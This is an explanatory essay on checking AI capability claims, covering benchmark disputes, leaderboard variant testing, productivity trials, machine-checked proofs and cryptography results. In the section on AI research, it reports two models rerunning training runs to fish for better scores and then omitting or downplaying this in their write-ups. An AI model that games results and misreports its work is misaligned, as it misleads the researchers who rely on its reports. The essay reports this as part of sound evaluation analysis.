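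Mitchell objects that exams written for people rest on assumptions about people. We assume that a student who can answer a question can also answer a slightly different version, and that no student has memorised a large part of the internet. A professor had given ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to a business school exam question. Mitchell wrote a new question that tested the same concept, and ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. AI systems can also use shortcuts. Researchers found that one program for spotting skin cancer relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because photographs of malignant tumours were more likely to include one.

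One failed question is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would fail, and no evidence about the models of 2026. Mitchell has since used a more systematic method, which she describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 talk. Her group gave people and three AI models puzzles in which they had to work out the rule that changes one grid of coloured squares into another, and asked them to state the rule in words. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the other cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples by accident. A score based only on the finished grids would have hidden this difference. But the models had usually found the right rule, so shortcuts explain only part of their success.

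### When a company wants a low score

Companies also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A company that wants to release its model benefits from a low score on these tests. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the results published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely justified the companies' conclusions.

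OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain why it concluded from these results that o3 couldn't yet do so. DeepMind published six results from multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant.

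The companies could reasonably reply that knowing the right answers is different from succeeding in a laboratory. Critics of the bar exam result make a similar argument about legal practice. But readers can't assess this defence unless the companies say which result would have changed their minds.

The number of attempts a model gets matters as much to these scores as the prompt does to those in a launch announcement. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of whether a model could do AI research. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Outsiders who repeated some other companies' tests also got higher scores. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked striking examples because the companies published too little for a systematic review. His criticism applies to their reports as of 2025.

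Chan describes a case in which the reported result depended on the statistical method. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of planning a biological weapon. Experts with access to the model did better at all five stages, and students with access did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests and reported no statistically significant effect.

Researchers have good reason to be stricter when they run several tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A common remedy is to divide the 5% by five, so that each result must pass a 1% threshold. But Chan argues that OpenAI had only one question, whether GPT-4 helped with the whole task. When he considered the five stages together, the improvement was significant. His reading fits the purpose of the test better, since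 a small gain at every stage could add up to a large one.

### The "AGI era"

OpenAI made its broadest claim on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates ordinary computer programs much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

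Brockman was more cautious elsewhere, saying that people might look back in a few years and decide AGI had been created around this time, and that "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, left out the "might". Constantin also points out that a US government review Brockman had cited was voluntary and did not amount to official clearance.

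Independent researchers and benchmark creators told Live Science that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts and did not demonstrate general intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs the best-known competition for grid puzzles like those Mitchell used, declined to call the model AGI (Ganglani, 2026, *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?*). *Humanity's Last Exam* had already warned that a high score on its benchmark would not by itself be evidence of AGI.

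The objection about prompts is weaker than it sounds. If a carefully written prompt gets a model to do a job well, the model can do that job, and a business can reuse the prompt. The objection matters more for claims about general ability, because a worker who needed specially written instructions for every new task would not seem very autonomous.

The two sides mainly disagree about what the scores mean. To test Astra against OpenAI's definition, someone would have to decide which jobs count as economically valuable work, choose the people to compare it with, and measure how often it finishes those jobs correctly without help. Baack and colleagues found the same gap in a widely cited 2023 framework that ranks AI systems by "levels of AGI". One level requires a system to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, but the framework doesn't specify which adults or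 how many tasks.

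## What outsiders found when they ran their own tests, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has agreed on what to measure to decide whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, but most claims in launch announcements are narrower. They give a percentage on a named benchmark or a place in a ranking, which an outsider with access to the model can try to reproduce. Outsiders did this many times in 2025 and 2026. Some claims proved weaker than announced and others held up, and several of the outsiders' own results were out of date within a year or two.

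### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath problems

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In a livestream reported by BusinessGhana, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model on the market scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the research institute Epoch AI. He said o3 could "get over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers a question.

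OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch ran it on FrontierMath and published the results on 18 April. The released model solved about 10% of the problems. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) compares this result with OpenAI's December claim. For a test of 290 problems, the formula in Section 1 gives that score a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Dataconomy (2025) suggests that the two tests may have used different settings or different versions of o3. The December version used more computing power, as BusinessGhana also reports. Epoch had also enlarged its problem set between the tests. OpenAI's published results from December included a lower score close to the one Epoch measured, but the company emphasized the higher one. The 25% was probably accurate, but it described o3 running with a very large amount of computing power, and customers got a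 version that used less.

In January 2025 Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch said it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and admitted that it had not been clear enough about the relationship. The public had learned of the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in a public comment, quoted by The Decoder, that OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

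Epoch AI withheld the solutions to some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI, which later allowed a partial check on whether OpenAI's access to the other solutions mattered. Early in 2026, Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, a newer OpenAI model. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and those whose solutions it didn't. Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems.

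| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 (290 problems) | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have scored higher in the left-hand column of both rows. It scored higher in one row and lower in the other, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. However, Epoch had withheld the solutions to only 53 of the 290 easier problems, so the difference on those problems has a margin of error of about 15 points, and this test would have missed a modest advantage. The test also cannot show whether o3 had such an advantage in 2024.

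The argument over 10% or 25% no longer matters for judging what AI can do in mathematics. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's Tier 4 score as 98%. Epoch's test correctly showed that the o3 on sale in April 2025 was bad at advanced mathematics, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude the same about the models available 17 months later.

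Epoch has since helped build a test that models can't pass by remembering answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems from a list of 652 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. This is lower than o3's 10%, but o3 was answering questions that mathematicians had already solved.

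### Two scores for the same model

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra also got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% in its launch announcement. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% with one setup and 62.7% with another.

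The difference came from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same kind of memory. The 99.9% score is still legitimate, since a business can use the same memory features, and the run that used them cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Readers could see how the harness affected the score because an outside body had run both tests and published both results. With o3, they had to piece the explanation together four months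 after the announcement.

### Llama 4 and the voting leaderboard

Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. That put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A visitor to the site types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a visitor prefers A is

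P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Two models with equal scores would each win half their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of them.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", but this was easy to overlook. Willison first reported the ranking as Maverick's in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and later added a correction. The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the contests, which showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. When they tested the released version, it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in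 benchmark rankings*.

Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. The score reflected voters' real preference, but for a version that Meta had not released. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was on bad terms with the company and had had little to do with its language models for some time, but the public record supports him on this point.

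### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on about two million contests and 243 models to describe a less obvious way to get a high score. Some companies had tested many variants of a model on the leaderboard under false names, and only the scores of the models they later released became public. Meta had tested 27 variants shortly before the Llama 4 launch, and Google had tested 10 between January and March.

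This practice inflates scores even if every variant is equally good. Suppose all 27 have a true score of 1,400. Their measured scores will still differ, because different visitors vote on different answers. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, most will fall between 1,380 and 1,420, and their average will be close to the truth. But the company publishes only the highest, which belongs to the variant that was luckiest with its voters. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then on average

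best score = true score + m × standard error

where m depends only on the number of variants. For 27 variants m is 2.0, so the best one will score about 1,420 although no variant is better than 1,400. The table shows the expected bonus for other cases.

| Variants tested | m | Bonus if the standard error is 10 | Bonus if the standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
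| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

A user would hardly notice a 20-point lead, since it means winning 53% of contests instead of 50%. But many models on the leaderboard have almost the same score, so a lead that small can span several ranks. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operators, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

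Arena replied that the margins of error on those scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Arena's argument about the size of the effect was stronger. It estimated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, which fits the formula with a standard error of about 5. This bonus also shrinks after release, because new votes don't depend on earlier luck. If the final score combines 3,000 old votes with 9,000 new ones, about a quarter of the bonus remains.

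The researchers' own simulation suggested larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in one place, and testing 20 adds about 50 in another. Arena objected that they had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. It also argued that real variants differ in quality, and that a good benchmark should help a company find its best one. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference in quality. Helping a company find its best variant is a fair defence of private testing if the company then releases that variant, but Meta released something else. Outsiders can't tell how much private testing raised Meta's score, because the other variants' scores are still secret.

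Singh and colleagues also complained that visitors' requests, which are useful for training, were shared unevenly. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

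Both sides had a stake in this dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had models on the leaderboard. Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, and it now sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks, as Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* describes. Still, the rules improved as a result of the dispute. Arena's April 2026 policy marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A company that wants a score before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Companies can still test several variants, and Arena still sends those results only to them, although the researchers had wanted it to publish every score.

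### A trial with experienced programmers

Employers want to know whether AI helps programmers finish sooner, which a benchmark of correct code doesn't measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial to find out, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

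Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards they thought the reduction had been 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The trial showed that users' satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence that it helps. The 16 developers were experts who had just done the work, but they were still wrong about whether the tool had helped, and a survey of them would have found a 20% gain. The trial didn't refute an advertised figure, since no company had claimed one for these particular programmers.

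The slowdown was easy to over-generalise. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for an assistant to add, and their projects had high standards. A newcomer to the same code might have gained a lot. The trial also covered only tools available from February to June 2025.

METR began a larger experiment that August and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the original trial now finished about 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits finished about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger because many developers had stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the remaining ones would understate its benefit. The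 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about early 2025 and can't be taken as a description of the tools of December 2026.

### Can AI do AI research?

The broadest recent claims are about AI systems that help to build their successors. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration*. In October, its agents (models that carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves) completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that results depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching over a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

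A month earlier, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) had described a test by Epoch AI with a much less flattering result. Epoch chose a recent paper on SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. It asked two models that had not seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to start from a strong existing method and invent a technique that worked better. Each had 3,000 hours of specialised computing and no internet access. Epoch then compared each model's improvement with SDPO's.

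GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for this and excluding gains from rerunning the same experiment, Epoch put the figure at 15%. The model apparently achieved this by copying earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, which partly reflected luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's staff found this by reading the models' working notes, which takes time and would cancel out some of the benefit of having AI do the research.

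The figures of 46% and 15% measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is the share of short jobs its agents finished among those its researchers gave them. A person had already decided that each job was worth doing and could take over if the agent failed. Epoch's 15% measures how far a model got on one long project when it also had to supply the idea. Suppose a project consists of ten jobs of a few hours each, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all ten without help is 0.46¹⁰, or about 0.04%, but a researcher who redid the failed jobs would still be spared nearly half the work.

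OpenAI's figure depends on which jobs its staff choose to delegate to agents. They may keep the jobs that agents do badly for themselves, which would raise the success rate, or hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger because they can't see the jobs or check who counted them as complete.

Anyone can read how Epoch's test worked, but it covered only one paper, which Epoch chose because the paper's method had succeeded. Most human researchers would also fail to match a published advance on demand. METR (2026) notes that most tests of this kind report either no human results or only what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours, and that the problems often don't resemble research at the leading companies.

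Before Epoch finished writing up its results, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Both models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without mentioning its source. But neither model fully matched the paper, which suggests that carrying out a known idea was still difficult for them.

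Epoch concluded that AI was still far from automating AI research, although recent models did much better than those from a year earlier. This is compatible with AI already speeding up that research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study conducted inside Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times).

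### Hurricanes and freelance work

Some of the clearest confirmations of AI's abilities come from weather forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center compares each forecast of a storm's position with where the storm went. Nobody can leak the answer in advance, and a developer can't choose the storms or withdraw a bad forecast.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has done well under these conditions. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the center ranks it among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compared it with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead,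 and predicted their strength about as well. If the official forecast missed by 200 miles on average, a 30% improvement would reduce that to 140, which could change which towns have to evacuate.

The 30% is the best figure from an unfinished season, so it may not last. The center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025 and look at DeepMind's forecasts before issuing their own, so the comparison also doesn't show how AI performs against people working without it. But a company that claimed only that its model was among the best available would have supporting evidence from a government agency with nothing to sell.

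*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects. Many benchmark scores were already high by then, so this was a useful warning to anyone planning to replace freelancers.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, while its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points, so the lead over the other two models and the rise from 2.5% are probably not due to chance.

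Outside researchers had designed this test and chosen the projects, which removed much of the freedom that companies usually have. But Anthropic chose to publish the result and the effort setting, and it had a new model to sell. The figure therefore deserves more trust than a score on a company's own benchmark, but somewhat less than one from an outside tester. Even by this figure, the agent fell short of the professional in almost six projects out of ten. A client can judge the risk of hiring a freelancer by looking at past work, but the index doesn't show in advance which projects the agent will fail.

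### Where outside tests are plentiful

Anyone choosing between released models in 2026 can find independent scores quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every major model, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall when it came out on 18 November, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also found that Neon matched Anthropic's best models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Buyers need to know the cost as well as the score, and companies rarely lead with a comparison that favours a rival. Vals AI tests models on legal, financial and tax work, and Epoch AI and Arena publish results for most leading models.

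These organisations mostly use tasks that take minutes or hours and have answers that a computer can check or a visitor can judge quickly. Such tests are easy to repeat when a new model appears, but they were not cheap in 2026. A single ARC-AGI-3 run of GPT-6 Astra cost more than half the $38,000 in fees that Stanford's researchers paid to test 30 models in 2022. Running one model on all 68 Erdős problems can cost up to $20,400.

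Testers' funding sources differ in how much they threaten independence. Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The grant makes Epoch far less dependent on AI companies than it was when it needed a sponsor for FrontierMath. Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. Some testers also need help other than money, such as the early access to GPT-5.4 that let Epoch publish its scores so soon.

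Outside tests are much scarcer for work that takes weeks, because someone has to pay people to do the same work for comparison and pay experts to judge the results. Few outside tests also measure how AI affects people who use it every day. METR's first trial took months and involved only 16 programmers, and its second ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. It may soon be hard to find anyone willing to join the comparison group.

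Research inside AI companies is even harder to test, because the tasks and often the models are secret. In November 2026 the British government's testing institute, AISI, published its *Technical primer* on the use of AI to build AI. The primer warns that progress could become too fast for people to measure what the systems can do and assess the risks. Epoch's researchers had already faced this problem on a small scale, when two new models came out before they had finished writing about the old ones.

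## Claims about models the public cannot use, 2019 to 2026

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full model. In *Better language models and their implications*, the company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and offered a much smaller version instead. Packt reported that OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

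### What outsiders learned about GPT-2

Anyone could try the small version of GPT-2, but outsiders could judge the full model only from text that OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI posted hundreds of unselected samples and, for each passage it showcased, gave the number of attempts the model had needed. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) praised this as unusual, but asked how many different prompts OpenAI had tried before choosing the ones it displayed. Without that number, it was harder for readers to judge how typical the showcased passages were, even when they knew how many attempts each had taken.

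Researchers disagreed about the decision. In The Gradient, *OpenAI* urged the company to publish the model, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that caution was justified.

In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI withheld the full model, two graduate students at Brown University built their own copy, though neither had a background in language modelling. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI released larger and larger versions, and it published the complete model that November.

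Outsiders could then confirm that GPT-2 wrote as fluently as OpenAI had said. The warning about misuse had less support. OpenAI had looked for malicious uses of the versions available by late summer and found none. That is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because the full model was not yet public and people who flood websites with fake text rarely report doing so. Nobody knows whether delaying the release prevented any misuse.

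### Mathematics from unreleased models

By 2026, companies regularly announced what their unreleased models had done. Outsiders can check some of these announcements thoroughly and others hardly at all. Mathematical proofs are the easiest to check, because their correctness doesn't depend on who wrote them.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a challenge that gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished problems from the mathematicians' own research. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran an internal model on all ten. Its chief scientist first said that six answers were probably right, then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. OpenAI had not chosen the problems, so everyone could see how many the model had failed to solve.

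In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the release was fairly transparent, but pointed out that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each solution without saying how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%.

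On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by a model it had not released. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts, but none of the three withdrawn, came with code for Lean, the proof-checking language introduced in Section 6.

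### What a proof checker certifies

To use Lean, someone writes both the theorem and its proof as computer code. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. If the code passes, the proof establishes the formal statement, and a reader can accept it without trusting the company or knowing anything about the model.

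But someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement would be false.

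That slip does no harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the programmer writes a theorem about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is trivially true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof.

Some statements are short enough to check at a glance. In one of its October results, OpenAI states that the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). By contrast, the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code just to state.

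The code may also prove less than the paper claims. Xena counted 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13%), the code did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could wrongly assume that a computer had checked the main theorem.

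The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. AI agents found several in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes the response. Users can now check a proof with four additional kernels, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

Running the check also requires a powerful enough computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long and his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores. He expects OpenAI's results to pass the remaining checks, which anyone with the skill and hardware can run.

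### Progress on 9% of the problems

Lean cannot show how much help a model had or how often it failed. For the October release, OpenAI did disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems. The rate of progress was therefore

372 / 4,000 ≈ 9%

Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. The other 94% shouldn't count against the model, because these were open problems and nearly every mathematician who had worked on them had failed too. But a mathematician who wants to use such a model needs to know whether to expect an answer nearly every time or about one time in seventeen.

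The rate also doesn't show how the model failed on the other 3,600 or so problems. If it reported that it had found no proof, a user would have lost only time. If it wrote a plausible but false proof for each, someone would have had to find the mistakes.

Outsiders know less about how much help the model had. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Human help can matter a great deal. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes four mathematicians who worked with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system for months and learned to write better prompts. They made small improvements on 23 of 67 problems (34%). That rate is much higher than OpenAI's, but the advances were smaller and experts guided the system.

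An independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, which OpenAI had consulted, asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and cost behind each result. It also asked them to stop testing private models on hard mathematics, because it feared a "two-tier system" in which the companies get far ahead of everyone else. OpenAI gave an average cost, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT's most expensive reasoning mode. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI defended further testing as a way to develop tools for scientists sooner.

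A mathematical paper can be correct and still fall short of the field's scholarly customs. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), several mathematicians accused OpenAI of poor scholarship over the August papers. OpenAI replied that it was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians".

### Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography

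On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that unreleased Claude models had found in lattice cryptography. This kind of encryption hides a secret in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, which is easy to navigate with the key and very hard without it. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to protect data from future quantum computers. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), people had speculated online about a "bombshell" for days before the announcement.

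Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, two weeks before publishing them. The group published its own assessment the same day as the results. Anthropic's proofs were machine-checked in Lean, so the panel's contribution was to explain what they meant for people who use the standards.

The main result is a quantum attack whose running time grows more slowly than anyone had thought possible as one measure of the grid's size, n, increases. With the other measures fixed, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the time as

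n^O(log n)

The O hides a constant that can be large. If we ignore it and use logarithms to base 2, an attack on a grid with n = 256 takes 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, and one with n = 512 takes 512⁹ = 2⁸¹. Doubling n from 256 to 512 therefore multiplies the work by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. If the work instead doubled every time n rose by one, the same change would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

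This is less alarming for anyone who relies on the standards than it sounds, because the hidden constant is enormous. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from feasible. The standards also keep n at 256 and add strength by increasing a different parameter, so the calculation above does not describe how they scale.

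Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic itself had said the attack had no practical consequences for present systems. However, the panel expected improvements to the attack and advised organisations to choose the highest security level they could support.

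Outsiders had more difficulty with what Anthropic had not found. The company said its models had discovered no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The value of that statement depends on how hard they looked. Suppose a cryptographer thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain weakness exists. If the search had an 80% chance of finding it, coming back empty-handed lowers the cryptographer's estimate to

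(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If the search had only a 10% chance of finding it, the estimate barely changes, to 9%. The panel treated Anthropic's findings as meaningful support for some systems. It also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. Nobody knew its function as of early October. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared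 with Claude.

Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

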